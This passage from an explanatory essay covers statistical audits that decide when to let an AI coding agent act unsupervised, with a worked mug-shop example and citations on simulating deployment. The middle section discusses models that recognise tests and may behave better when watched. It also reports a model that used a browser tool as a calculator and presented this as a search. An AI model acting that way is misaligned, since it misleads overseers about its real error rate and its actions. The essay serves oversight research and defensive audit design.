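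OpenAI replaced GPT-5 with GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and then GPT-5.4 between August 2025 and March 2026, or about one new model every ten weeks. If the mug shop's agent takes 20,000 actions in ten weeks and the owner checks every one without finding a mistake, the upper bound on its error rate is about 15 in 100,000. The break-even rate for deleting orders without a backup is 1.1 in 100,000, so the shop could not show that the agent meets it before the next model arrived.

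The old evidence still has some value. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes replaying recent conversations using a new model and counting what goes wrong. The typical forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. The full paper by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, compares this method with assuming that the new model will misbehave as often as the old one. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was closer in only 11 of 20 categories, but it was closer in 8 of the 11 where behaviour had changed by at least half. Its worst forecast was 21 times too low, for how often the model used a browser tool as a calculator and presented this as a search. OpenAI also says that the method can't measure behaviours rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages.

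For smaller changes, such as a stricter approval rule, Zhao, Xu and colleagues reuse the log up to the point where the changed system would first act differently. In their experiment, they couldn't tell from 7,200 logged runs alone whether either of two new rules was acceptable. They then reran only the runs that each rule would have interrupted, starting from saved states. This led to the same decisions as a live test but took half as many calls to the agent.

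### Agents that recognise a test

This calculation fails if the agent behaves better when it detects a test. Suppose an agent makes no mistakes in tests it recognises and gets 1 percent of its actions wrong everywhere else. If it recognises 99 percent of tests, only 30 of 3,000 test actions reflect its normal behaviour, and there is a 74 percent chance that none of those 30 contains a mistake. The team would then conclude that the error rate is below 0.1 percent, when in normal use it is 1 percent. A larger test of the same kind would help only by adding more actions that the agent doesn't recognise as tests.

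Models can recognise tests. When OpenAI asked GPT-5.2 to classify conversations, the model labelled coding benchmarks such as SWE-bench as tests almost 100 percent of the time, compared with 5.4 percent for real traffic and 5.1 percent for replayed traffic. According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), an outside evaluator declined to give a verdict on one frontier model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often.

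It is less clear whether models act differently when they recognise a test. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) cites studies that link test awareness to more refusals and inflated safety scores. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reviews mixed evidence. Changing a model's internal sense of being tested shifts its behaviour, but the size and even the direction of the shift differ between models. Adding or removing written remarks about a test has had at most small effects on the answers of open-weight models. Most of this work concerns harmful requests and deception rather than ordinary coding mistakes, which an agent may not be able to avoid just by trying harder.

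The best protection is to sample real work after the agent has acted, so that nothing distinguishes an audited action from any other.

### A workable procedure

A team can do all this with ordinary logs and a few days of an auditor's time:

1. Record every action in order, with the agent's permissions and the versions of the model and tools.
2. Sort the actions into classes by how much damage they could do. Give each class an error limit and a sample size before looking at any results.
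3. Audit a random sample from every class, and a larger share of the risky ones.
4. In the risky classes, let the agent propose actions without carrying them out.
5. Where a class meets its limit, let the agent act alone on a small share of the work, then on more, and keep auditing.
6. Withdraw the permission under a rule written in advance.

The order of the actions matters because a log that records only whether harm occurred can't show whether stopping earlier would have prevented it. Fixing the sample size in advance prevents a team from sampling until the numbers look good, which would eventually let a bad agent pass. *READY or Not* (2026) applies the same principle to business agents, choosing the acceptance rule on one set of cases and calculating the 95 percent bound on another. *Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026) has experts grade a pilot, then picks the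 rule that releases the most work unreviewed while capping the chance that the rule's error rate exceeds the limit. The experts grade the answers each rule would release because the agent's error rate on those answers could differ from its average over all its work.

Ten weeks at the mug shop might look like this, using the earlier break-even rates and invented audit results. Each audited edit comes from a different run, and we assume the auditor catches every mistake.

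| Action | Taken | Audited | Wrong | Upper bound | Break-even rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading a project file | 15,000 | 300 | 0 | 1% | Checking never pays |
| Editing a file on a separate branch | 4,100 | 200 | 4 | 5.1% | 5.6% |
| Merging a change to the checkout page | 400 | 100 | 4 | 10% | 3.0% |
| Deleting orders, with a tested backup | 500 | 500 | 0 | 0.6% | 0.22% |

The owner can stop approving edits. Merges still need review, because their error rate could be from 1.5 to 10 percent and the best estimate, 4 percent, is above break-even. Auditing the reads is still useful because it shows whether any harmful actions were logged as reads by mistake.

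The agent has made no wrong deletions, but it has made too few deletions to show that it meets the threshold. The owner needs about 1,360 correct ones, which would take 27 weeks, and the model will probably be out of use by then. The owner could instead give the agent 900 different deletion requests from older logs and not run the commands it proposes. If all 900 are right, the total reaches 1,400 and the upper bound on the error rate falls to 0.21 percent, just under the limit. If the auditor catches only 90 percent of wrong deletions, the total needed rises to about 1,520.

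Withholding a command also changes what happens next, so only the first withheld action in each run is fully realistic. OpenAI addressed this by having another model simulate the results of tool calls. When that model had access to the code and past results, a judge could barely tell the simulated runs from real ones.

Once edits no longer need approval, the owner might audit 50 a week and restore approvals if five or more are wrong. At the usual 2 percent error rate, chance alone would trigger this rule about once in six years. If the rate jumped to 10 percent, the rule would trigger within two weeks about 80 percent of the time. For deletions, one mistake is enough to restore approvals, because it would raise the bound to 0.34 percent. The owner should also restore approvals after a new model, a new tool or a move to another codebase, until the agent has passed a fresh audit.
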